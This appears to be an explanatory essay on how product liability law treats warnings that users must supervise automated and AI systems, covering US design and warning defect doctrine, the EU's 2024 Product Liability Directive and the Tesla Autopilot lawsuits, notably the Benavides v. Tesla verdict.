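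Even when checking is worth the cost, it prevents only part of the loss. The check misses 60 percent of the errors, so with $10,000 at stake, it reduces the average loss from $200 per answer to $120. A user who follows the instruction to check will still regularly pass on wrong answers.

The table shows what happens as the system improves. The catch rate stays at 40 percent and the check still costs $3.

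| Share of answers that are wrong | Loss from an error | Average saving from a check | Worth checking? | Errors that get through per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | $0.80 | No | 2,000 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $80 | Yes | 1,200 |
| 0.08% | $10,000 | $3.20 | Yes | 48 |
| 0.07% | $10,000 | $2.80 | No | 70 |

In the last row, the system is slightly better and the user has sensibly stopped checking, so more errors get through than before, 70 instead of 48. This increase happens only around the point where checking stops being worthwhile, and both numbers are tiny compared with 1,200. Still, a seller can't assume that every improvement in a model reduces the number of errors that get through, or that an uncaught error means the user was negligent. At an error rate of 0.07 percent, skipping the check is the right decision, even though the user will occasionally lose $10,000.

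Users probably won't keep catching 40 percent of errors either, because people find a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. This makes each check less valuable and gives users another reason to stop checking.

A bigger problem is that users have to guess p, the share of answers that are wrong. They base the guess on the errors they have noticed, so the errors they miss make a system look better than it is. Suppose a user believes 0.05 percent of answers are wrong when the true figure is 2 percent. With $10,000 at stake, the user would value the check at $2 and skip it, although it is worth $80. Sellers can measure error rates far better than an individual user can, and publishing those rates for particular kinds of question would help users decide when to check.

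Sellers can also make AI answers quicker to check, but some aids can make people less accurate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people judging whether AI answers were correct. People who got relevant passages from the source worked faster than those who got the full document, and judged about as well. Those who got an AI's explanation of whether the source supported the answer also worked quickly, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. The passages and the explanation both reduced c, but the explanation also reduced f.

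Checking also has to take less time than the AI saves. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care practices found that AI drafts could in some cases add editing work for clinicians. If a doctor needs four minutes to write a reply and five to check a draft properly, a doctor who follows an instruction to check every draft loses the time the product was supposed to save.

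## How product liability law weighs a warning against a safer design

When a user misses an AI system's error and someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide whether the seller's warning was enough. In the United States, the injured person usually sues under product liability law, which varies by state. They generally have to prove that the product was defective when it left the seller and that the defect caused the injury.

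A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a single unit, such as a bad weld. A design defect makes every unit less safe than it reasonably should be, and a warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings. Disputes about supervising AI systems mostly involve design and warning defects, because the system usually works as the seller designed it.

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. A supervision warning can help the seller under either test. For example, a carmaker can argue that nobody who was told to stay fully attentive expected the car to handle everything. The plaintiff can answer that the advertisements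 led buyers to expect that.

Most American courts require a plaintiff with a design claim to identify a reasonable alternative design, according to *Fixing Failure to Warn* (Twerski and Henderson, 2015). The plaintiff must show that the seller could have used this safer design at the time of sale, that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe, and that it would have prevented or reduced the harm. Warning claims are often easier to bring, because many courts let plaintiffs assert that a warning was inadequate without proposing a better one.

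Twerski and Henderson want courts to require plaintiffs to propose a specific alternative warning and prove that it would have helped. That would make it hard to win a claim over a warning to supervise, because Tesla's wording is already clear and urging people to be attentive did not help the watchers in Mackworth's experiments. A plaintiff hurt by a driver's lapse in attention probably has a better chance with a design claim.

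### Comment j and comment l

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements of the law. They don't bind courts, but many courts adopt their rules. Section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts (1965) made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, so even a careful seller can be liable. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court quoted the official comments that explain how this Restatement and its successor treat warnings.

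Under comment j to section 402A, a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that is safe when the user follows the warning isn't defective.

The Third Restatement's volume on products (1998), which Twerski and Henderson helped draft, rejects this approach. Comment l to section 2 states that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." A seller who can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The comment gives the same reasons as researchers who study warnings: a warning may not reach users, and those it reaches may be inattentive or unmotivated to follow it.

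Suppose a company sells a driving system that is safe only if the driver watches it for two hours without a lapse, and the company clearly warns buyers of this. After 97 minutes a driver's mind wanders for four seconds, and the car hits a cyclist.

Under comment j, the company wins the design claim because the system is safe if the driver follows the warning, even though hardly anyone could follow it. The cyclist's best reply is that comment j lets sellers assume compliance only when that assumption is reasonable, which is hard to argue when the company's own data show drivers looking away. This reading makes comment j more sensible, but it also removes most of the protection sellers want from it.

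Under comment l, the result depends on whether a safer design was available. If a camera that slowed the car when the driver stopped responding would have prevented the crash at a reasonable cost, the design is defective despite the warning. But if no such design was available, adequate warnings will "normally be sufficient". The cyclist could then lose under the Third Restatement too, even though the instruction was just as impossible to follow.

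The cyclist might argue that the company should have sold a simpler system that left the steering to the driver. Twerski and Henderson write that the alternative has to be a safer version of the same product, not an entirely different category. The company would say that a car that can't steer itself is a different category. The cyclist seems more likely to succeed by arguing that the company should have restricted the system to roads it handles well.

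### The garbage truck

On October 14, 1970, Leslie Uloth, a laborer for the town of Amesbury, Massachusetts, filled in for a sick colleague on a garbage truck. Workers rode on a step at the back, a foot below a sill. Eleven seconds after someone started the truck's blade, it came down to the sill and met the edge of the hopper like a pair of scissors.

Ten minutes into the job, Uloth started the blade and lit a cigarette. He heard the engine get louder, thought the truck was leaving and jumped onto the step. He lost his balance, and the blade cut off his foot.

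In *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (1978), the manufacturers argued that the truck had worked as intended, that the danger was obvious, and that a designer may expect users to heed warnings. The jury had found that the manufacturers weren't negligent in failing to warn. Justice Abrams of the state's highest court held that none of this ruled out negligent design.

Abrams wrote that a warning doesn't prevent injuries from "instinctual reactions, momentary inadvertence, or forgetfulness", and that a worker may have to choose between using a dangerous machine and quitting. If a slight change in design would prevent a serious injury, the designer can't avoid liability simply by warning. A case may go to a jury if the plaintiff can show a design change that would reduce the risk without undue cost or interference with how the machine works. Uloth's expert had testified that available safety devices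 would have made the truck much less dangerous.

The Third Restatement bases an illustration of comment l on this accident, but adds a sign in large red letters telling workers to keep their hands and feet away. Uloth had never received a warning about the blade, so his case is weak evidence of how people respond to clear warnings, although the court's rule covers such warnings too. The reasoning applies even more strongly to supervision, because Uloth needed to avoid one mistake in 11 seconds, while the driver in the two-hour example must avoid any lapse for the whole trip. Courts still rely on the decision, and Go Syfert's page on *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* lists a citation by a federal appeals court in 2026.

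### The exploding tire

Roberto Martinez was inflating a 16-inch truck tire on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. A label on the tire, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, warned users never to combine those sizes because doing so could cause severe injury or death. It also warned them never to lean over the tire, and to use an extension hose along with a safety cage, a vehicle axle or a mounting machine with a hold-down device. Martinez leaned over the tire and used none of this equipment.

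He had just taken a 16-inch tire off the rim, so he assumed the rim was 16 inches too. A coworker testified that the shop's mounting machine was broken and that he had repeatedly asked for repairs, though their employer said the machine could still have held the tire. Nobody showed that the shop had a cage or an extension hose. So even a worker who believed the label might not have known that it applied to this rim, and might not have had the tools to follow it.

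Martinez claimed that the manufacturer, Uniroyal Goodrich, should have used a stronger bead, the ring of steel wire that holds a tire to its rim. He didn't claim that the warning was inadequate. Goodrich's bead had a splice that could break during mounting. The alternative was a thicker single wire, wound by computer without the weak splice. Goodrich's own expert testified that on the wrong rim the spliced bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the single wire would hold to at least 130.

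A competitor put the single-wire bead in the same type of tire in 1982. Goodrich adopted it for another type in 1991, a year after making Martinez's tire. In 1976, a company that later merged into Goodrich tested a tire on the wrong rim, expecting it to explode at 73 pounds per square inch. The test's stated purpose was to produce evidence for lawsuits over broken beads.

The jury found the tire defective and Goodrich entirely responsible. It awarded $5.5 million for the family's losses, before subtracting a settlement with the companies behind the rim. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the finding 5-4. The majority refused to follow comment j, because people often fail to follow even basic warnings. It held that a jury should still weigh the label, along with the alternative design and other evidence.

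The four dissenting justices would have ruled that the label made the tire reasonably safe as a matter of law. They noted that few reported accidents involved tires with this label. By Goodrich's account, 33 of 34 other lawsuits over mismatched tires involved tires without the picture. The label may have worked well, but older tires had also had more time to cause accidents, and no one can calculate the accident rate for either kind from lawsuits alone.

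The majority had the better argument. Even if the label prevented most explosions, a jury could reasonably conclude that a stronger bead would have prevented more at an acceptable cost. A Goodrich engineer agreed at trial that design matters more than warnings because users always encounter the design.

A plaintiff suing a carmaker could use the same kind of evidence, such as rivals' driver-monitoring cameras. Later software updates might also help, though federal courts generally don't admit safety changes made after an accident as proof of a defect. The alternative design doesn't have to be common. In *Osorio v. One World Techs., Inc.* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a man whose table saw lacked a device that retracts the blade when it touches flesh. His expert had presented the technology to the manufacturer in 2000.

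### Two cases that sellers won

Seventeen years after the tire case, the Texas court ruled for a seller in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak* (2015). A worker died when a portable lift tipped over as others tried to move it with him on the raised platform. Warnings on the lift and in its manual prohibited moving it this way. Chief Justice Hecht, who had written the dissent in the tire case, wrote for a 6-3 majority. He explained that a manufacturer is liable only if a safer alternative exists and the product's risks outweigh its usefulness.

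The majority found some evidence of a safer design but no evidence that the lift was unreasonably dangerous. The danger was obvious, Genie had sold more than 100,000 of the lifts, and the record contained no other misuse as extreme. The rarity of such accidents probably helped Genie more than the warnings did.

Warnings mattered more in *Hood v. Ryobi America Corp.* (1999), which a federal appeals court decided under Maryland law. Hood removed the guards from a new power saw, despite warnings on the saw and in its manual to keep them on. About 20 minutes later, the blade flew off and injured him. Hood said he had thought the guards only kept fingers and clothing away from the blade. The court held that the warnings were adequate even though they didn't mention that the blade could fly off, and that his design claim failed because he had altered the saw against clear instructions.

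Each warning prohibited a single deliberate act, so a court could follow both decisions and still hold that warning a driver to watch the road for two hours doesn't make a weak design safe.

### Is an inattentive user misusing the product?

An obvious danger usually defeats a warning claim, because a warning would tell the user nothing new. In an opinion reproduced by Go Syfert, a Massachusetts court gives the example that a user doesn't need to be told to keep an ax away from his foot. But as Twerski and Henderson point out, obviousness is no defense to a design claim if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the danger.

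A driver who feels alert may soon start missing hazards. This danger is less obvious than the danger of a crash, so a plaintiff could argue that the seller should have warned about it. Such a warning might help if it told drivers to take regular breaks, since breaks reduced the vigilance decrement in the laboratory.

Sellers also argue that the user misused the product. At oral argument in *Uniroyal v. Martinez* (1996), Goodrich's lawyer called putting the tire on the wrong rim "an obvious misuse". But designers generally have to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee, and a carmaker can foresee that drivers will stop paying attention.

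People's minds wander when they supervise something that rarely fails, so a driver whose attention drifts with both hands on the wheel isn't misusing the car. Using a phone is misuse, but a carmaker can foresee it and should design for it if a reasonable safeguard exists. Hanging a weight on the wheel to fool the sensor is closer to removing the guards from a saw, and the carmaker has a much better defense.

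The plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, not just that the user's carelessness was foreseeable. A kitchen knife, for example, has no such alternative. So this rule wouldn't make sellers pay for every kind of carelessness, even if, as they could object, almost every kind is foreseeable.

The user's carelessness can still reduce the damages under comparative fault, which divides them according to each party's share of the blame. A driver who lost $1 million and was 40 percent at fault would recover $600,000, though many states award nothing to a plaintiff who was more than half at fault. In some states each defendant pays only its own share, so a driver's inattention can also reduce what the carmaker owes an injured pedestrian. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the 2025 Miami case, divided the blame between Tesla and the driver.

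*General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999) shows how an owner's manual can count against an injured user. Sanchez left his pickup running without fully engaging park, and it rolled backward and killed him. The Texas Supreme Court agreed with GM that the jury's finding that Sanchez was 50 percent responsible had to stand. It held that users have no duty to discover or guard against a defect, but that other carelessness counts against them. Sanchez had taken none of the precautions in the manual, such as setting the parking brake.

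This distinction is hard to apply to supervised automation, because the seller tells the driver to guard against the system's failures. A driver who watched the road but didn't realize in time that the car would run a red light could argue that he only failed to guard against a defect. A driver who was texting broke a duty that every driver has, with or without the software. Courts could reasonably reduce the texting driver's damages but not the attentive driver's.

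A seller may also argue that the user accepted the risk. Abrams wrote that courts can rarely decide this without a jury, because it depends on what the particular person knew and understood. By that standard, tapping "I agree" is weak evidence that a user accepted the risk.

If the seller gave no adequate warning, many courts presume that the user would have followed one, unless the seller shows otherwise. This "heeding presumption" helps plaintiffs. Comment j rests on the same belief that people read and obey warnings, but it helps sellers who warn.

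The heeding presumption and comment j both assume that people read and follow warnings, which is doubtful. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* (Geistfeld, 1997) defends the presumption because of the incentives it creates. Few plaintiffs could prove what they would have done after reading a warning that didn't exist. If they had to, sellers would have too little reason to disclose risks that remain even when people use a product properly. Comment j has no comparable justification, since it rewards sellers for relying on a warning when they could have made the product safer.

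### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault because nobody was aboard when the barge broke loose and sank. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

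Hand concluded that someone should have been aboard the barge during working hours, when the harbor was busy. But he accepted that the attendant had to go ashore now and then, so the duty to keep watch had limits even in the case that made the formula famous.

A court comparing a safer design with a warning has to look at the harm that would still happen with the warning in place. Suppose, for illustration, one car in 50 has a dangerous software failure during its life, and a failure the driver misses causes $1 million in harm on average. A camera system costs $200 per car, including a dollar value for the annoyance of false alarms, and prevents 40 percent of the misses.

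| Share of failures drivers miss with only a warning | Expected loss per car | Loss the camera prevents | Worth $200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | No |
| 2% | $400 | $160 | No |
| 5% | $1,000 | $400 | Yes |
| 20% | $4,000 | $1,600 | Yes |

Comment j treats every case as if it belonged in the first row, where everyone complies and a better design is never worth buying. In this example, the camera is worth its cost once drivers miss more than 2.5 percent of failures. Given the attention research, it is hard to assume that drivers miss so few failures when failures are rare, but only data from real driving could establish the rate.

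The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. He and Jon Hirschoff later asked which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison.

For a driving system, the cheapest cost avoider (the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost) is often the seller. Tesla can collect data on failures from millions of cars and change the software in all of them, while a driver sees only a few failures and can't change the software. But only the driver can put the phone away or stay home when exhausted, and both take little effort. With a chatbot, the user may be the only one who knows that a figure will be used in a prescription. So the cheapest cost avoider can differ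 from one precaution to the next, even for the same product.

Drivers would still have reasons to be careful if the seller paid for crashes, because they can die in one and because comparative fault reduces what a careless driver recovers. This weakens the objection sellers can raise that liability would make drivers careless. A stronger objection is that lawsuits are expensive, and Geistfeld acknowledges that the costs of liability may exceed its benefits. Careful drivers would also help pay for careless ones if the seller raised its prices to cover the claims.

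### Warnings and informed choice

Some people reasonably want risky products, and a warning lets them decide for themselves. Geistfeld argues that design liability gives sellers a reason to add safety features that are worth their cost, but usually leaves buyers to decide whether the product is worth its remaining risk. Buyers can't decide well if they don't know that risk. Someone in an apartment might buy a gas grill without realizing that a leak indoors could cause an explosion, and the seller profits by not telling them.

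Buyers' ignorance can also make products less safe. In Geistfeld's example, a product has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1,000 injury, which costs buyers $10 on average. A $5 feature would remove the danger. Buyers who don't know about the risk choose the version without the feature because it is $5 cheaper, and on average they end up $5 worse off. A good warning would help them choose the safer version.

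This is a strong argument for telling buyers how often a system fails and what it can't do. Joan Spalding, the 89-year-old Tesla owner near Denver, could use that information to decide whether the car is safer than her own driving. The argument is weaker for telling people to stay attentive, because that instruction doesn't tell them how likely they are to succeed. Buyers who overestimate how attentive they will be will underestimate the risk, even if they know how often the software fails.

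One person's informed choice also doesn't justify imposing a risk on someone else. In a 1998 argument before the Texas Supreme Court about a cigarette lighter that wasn't child-resistant, a justice pointed out that a grandmother had chosen it over a safer one. But her choice couldn't count as consent for the grandchildren who might play with it. Pedestrians likewise don't choose the software in the cars around them.

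### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from December 9. The 1985 rules still cover products placed on the market earlier, although a substantial software update can count as a new product.

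Each member state must write the directive into its own law by December 9. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and the law firm knew of no public progress in five countries. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

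Article 4 defines products to include software. Recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers, even if the software runs in the cloud. It also says information is not a product, which leaves some doubt about whether a chatbot's false answer is a defect in the software or just bad information.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect rather than what an individual buyer hopes for. Courts must consider the product's labels, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use.

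Recital 31 says that warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". It adds that foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine user's behavior "resulting from a lack of concentration". Although the law covers products in general, this example closely describes a driver who stops paying attention.

In the two-hour example, the cyclist would have a good case under the directive. The public is arguably entitled to expect that a car won't depend on two hours of perfect attention. The directive also has no separate rule, as most American states do, requiring the cyclist to identify a reasonable alternative design, though a better product on the market doesn't prove a defect on its own. The company could reply that its instructions shape what people may expect, and that a recital helps courts interpret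 the law but isn't a rule. Courts will have to decide how far the word "otherwise" in Recital 31 lets warnings count when they judge whether a product is defective.

The driver's lapse also matters less to the cyclist's claim. Under Article 13, a court may reduce or reject a claim because of "the fault of the injured person", but an act or omission by a third party doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The driver is a third party to the cyclist's claim, so the company would owe the cyclist full compensation, although national law might let it recover part of the money from the driver. If the driver had been hurt instead, the court could reduce the award.

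Article 15 prevents sellers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person. A carmaker can't escape liability by having the driver accept all responsibility on the touchscreen, but it can still cite the warning as evidence that the driver was at fault.

Proving a defect should also become easier. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely, though the manufacturer may rebut that presumption. Under Recital 48, a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to qualify.

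The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property used only for work or data used professionally. If an AI agent deleted files, a claim could cover family photos but not a company's records. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan leaving clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Those clients would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

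The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

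## How the "driver must supervise" defence has fared in the Tesla cases

When people sue Tesla over Autopilot crashes, the company usually argues that it told the driver to watch the road. This defence helped Tesla win a trial in California and block punitive damages in a Florida case. It only partly worked in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Miami case that ended in a $243 million verdict.

### Where the warnings helped Tesla

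In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a curb on a city street with Autopilot on. Tesla pointed out that it had told drivers in the manual not to use Autopilot on city streets. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car couldn't drive itself, and they blamed driver distraction.

That October, a jury in Riverside County, California, cleared Tesla over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. Warnings mattered much less in this case. The jurors voted 9-3 that the car had no manufacturing defect, and Tesla argued that it wasn't clear Autopilot had been on.

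*Tesla v. Banner* (2025) was about punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Jeremy Banner died in 2019 when his Model 3 drove under a truck crossing the road. In car-defect cases, Florida allows punitive damages only for a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". A Florida trial judge let the plaintiff seek them, but a state appeals court blocked the claim. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in the Miami case, the appeals court reasoned that Autopilot was state-of-the-art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

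In *Banner*, the warnings served as evidence of Tesla's state of mind, because repeatedly telling drivers to pay attention makes a company look less indifferent to their lives. But the ruling covered only punitive damages, and a plaintiff can win ordinary damages for a defective design without proving that anyone was reckless.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

The most detailed account of the Miami case is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided what could go to trial. George McGee had owned his 2019 Model S for about three months and used it for a 100-mile trip between Boca Raton and the Florida Keys. On April 25, 2019, he was driving on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road where people often walk and park. Because the road wasn't a highway, Autopilot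 limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering itself. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard showed a message that cruise control would not brake.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ahead ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. The Tesla hit the side of the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly hurt.

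McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also testified that he knew the car wasn't self-driving and that stopping for signs was his job.

But the driver thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. Bloom compared him to a captain who is responsible for the voyage but trusts the first mate to step in. Someone can sincerely accept a duty to supervise and still believe that a short lapse won't matter.

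Tesla's reminders had done little to change McGee's habits. In three months he had 23 lockouts, which the court order calls "strikeouts". He learned that he could pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn Autopilot on again, which took him 2.5 minutes on average. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla pointed out that the car had detected his hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, so by the system's measure he was supervising while he reached for the floor.

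### Why the claims reached a jury

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to decide the case without a trial. To rule on that request, a judge reads the evidence in the plaintiffs' favor and asks only whether a reasonable jury could agree with them, so a claim that survives may still be wrong.

The plaintiffs alleged three design defects:

- Autopilot worked on roads that Tesla's own manual called unsuitable.
- It judged whether drivers were attentive by the force of their hands on the wheel.
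- It detected the obstacles but didn't warn McGee or brake.

Florida, unlike most states, lets plaintiffs win a design claim under the consumer-expectations test alone, without proving a reasonable alternative design.

Tesla replied that under industry guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use the system. Bloom pointed out that Tesla already prevented drivers from using automatic steering with a door open, with an unfastened seatbelt or above 90 mph. A jury could therefore reasonably ask why Tesla didn't also prevent them from using it on Card Sound Road.

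Tesla also argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. But under Florida law an injury can have several causes, and a defect only has to be a substantial one. Bloom held that a jury could find that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent, and that he would probably have paid more attention if he had been driving himself.

The warning claim depended on how the danger was described. Tesla said that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom asked instead whether it was obvious that drivers couldn't rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and decided that reasonable people could disagree, given the system's name and what Tesla had said about it. Her question better describes the risk that supervision creates, because a driver who thinks the car will brake for a parked SUV has less reason to leave a dropped phone on the floor.

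Bloom also held that the messages on the car's screen weren't enough for Tesla to win without a trial. They told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but didn't mention injury or death. Under Florida law that made them more like instructions than warnings.

The owner's manual did mention injury and death, and it told drivers not to use automatic steering where there might be pedestrians, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, not reading a warning usually defeats a claim that it was inadequate, because better wording wouldn't have helped. Bloom let the claim continue because the plaintiffs' expert said the touchscreen manual was hard to access, so a jury might blame Tesla for McGee's failure to read it.

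The claim that Tesla's warnings were inadequate seems weaker than the claim that the design was defective. McGee knew there was a manual, and he testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read its warnings. The plaintiffs took this as evidence that the wording was inadequate. It could equally mean that no wording would have changed his behavior, in which case Tesla would have had to address the problem through the car's design.

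### What the human-factors expert could tell the jury

Mary Cummings, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, was the plaintiffs' main witness on how people behave with automation. Tesla tried to exclude her testimony as speculation, but Bloom let her testify about the three alleged defects and about Tesla's warnings and lack of training. Bloom also let her tell the jury that McGee's complacency and confusion about Autopilot had led to the crash.

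Cummings drew partly on federal crash investigations for her opinion about wheel sensors. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB called the force on the steering wheel a "poor surrogate" for a driver's engagement. Tesla said the issue was irrelevant because McGee's hands were on the wheel. Bloom thought this was the problem, since a camera could have caught what the wheel sensor missed.

Her evidence about McGee himself was weaker. She had no study showing that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers, and she conceded that it would be speculative to say whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot. She also had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. But in a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (about 7 percent) thought the car could drive itself, which would be a lot of drivers in a large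 fleet.

Bloom allowed the testimony because an expert may rely on experience and Tesla could expose the gaps in cross-examination. An opinion needs much less support to be admitted in court than to be established as science. The jury heard a plausible account of complacency, but nobody had measured how much Autopilot increased the chance that McGee would look down.

The plaintiffs' other expert, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have kept Autopilot off that day or made McGee more careful. His "empirical study" consisted of informal conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom admitted the opinion anyway and noted that Tesla had since adopted a similar suspension policy. But she excluded his opinion that better training would have helped, because he never explained what Tesla should have taught.

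### A verdict that divided the blame

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. According to Insurance Journal, $19.5 million of that was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

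The driver's duty to supervise therefore helped Tesla. McGee's share of the blame reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. Most of the total award against Tesla was punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla's own conduct.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, that it had no duty to warn, and that the jury should never have heard statements by Elon Musk. Bloom refused in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported.

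Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The court doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. If it reverses on liability, Tesla could owe nothing or face a new trial. If it upholds liability and the compensatory award, the amount Tesla owes will depend on its ruling on the punitive damages.

| Possible ruling on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Total Tesla would owe |
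|---|---|---|
| Leave the award alone | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap it at three times Tesla's share of the losses | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limit it to Tesla's share of the losses | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Strike it out | $0 | $42.6 million |

Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says the right base is Tesla's $42.6 million share, and cites a 2023 case in which the Florida Supreme Court calculated the cap from an award already reduced for fault. It adds that under Bloom's approach, a company responsible for 1 percent of a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. This is a good argument for a smaller award, but it doesn't affect whether Autopilot was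 defective.

### The case for Tesla

Tesla's supporters start with McGee's behavior. He drove faster than the system's limit, ignored a message that the car wouldn't brake, and looked at the floor while approaching a stop sign. He agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that a carmaker doesn't need to warn people that driving this way is dangerous, and that a reasonably safe product doesn't become unsafe because a reckless person can misuse it. In its view, the verdict makes manufacturers insurers of everyone their customers hurt.

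They also say the plaintiffs wanted features that weren't standard in 2019, or that no car had. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, drove 2019 models from Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo toward the side of a parked vehicle at night, at about the speed of McGee's car. Tesla offered the tests as evidence that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could also have made the car brake for harmless objects, and a driver behind might then have hit it.

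This argument is persuasive for braking but not for restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. General Motors already limited its Super Cruise system to certain highways. Tesla objected that Super Cruise needed stricter safeguards because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. But Tesla's expert admitted that it could have restricted Autopilot and chose not to. The car also must have had some information about the road, because it had limited itself to 45 mph there.

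The Chamber also warns about hindsight. Six years passed between the crash and the trial, and in a fast-moving industry a rare feature can become common in that time. Florida law requires juries to judge a design by what was possible when the company made the product. The warning applies less to road restrictions and better driver monitoring, because the NTSB had recommended both in 2017 to Tesla, which never replied, and to five other carmakers.

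The broadest objection is that the verdict is an "innovation tax". If Tesla had sold the Model S without Autopilot, nobody could have sued it for failing to restrict Autopilot. The Chamber fears that companies will now leave out driver assistance that could prevent many more deaths than it causes. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia made a similar argument about the punitive award, as 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reported, citing Electrek. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems stalled in a state senate committee in March 2026.

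The evidence on Autopilot's overall effect on safety is unsettled. The objection would be strong if Autopilot clearly made driving safer, because pedestrians would then suffer if Tesla withdrew it. Tesla also didn't present all of Autopilot as a safety feature. In the manual, it told drivers that cruise control was for comfort and convenience and was "not a collision warning or avoidance system", which makes the system hard to defend in court as a safety technology.

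Liability also taxes some innovations more than others. A company can avoid much of this liability by adding a safeguard that costs less than the crashes it prevents, so liability rewards inventors of better driver monitoring. The tax argument is stronger against punitive damages, because a company can't easily plan for an award several times larger than its share of the harm.

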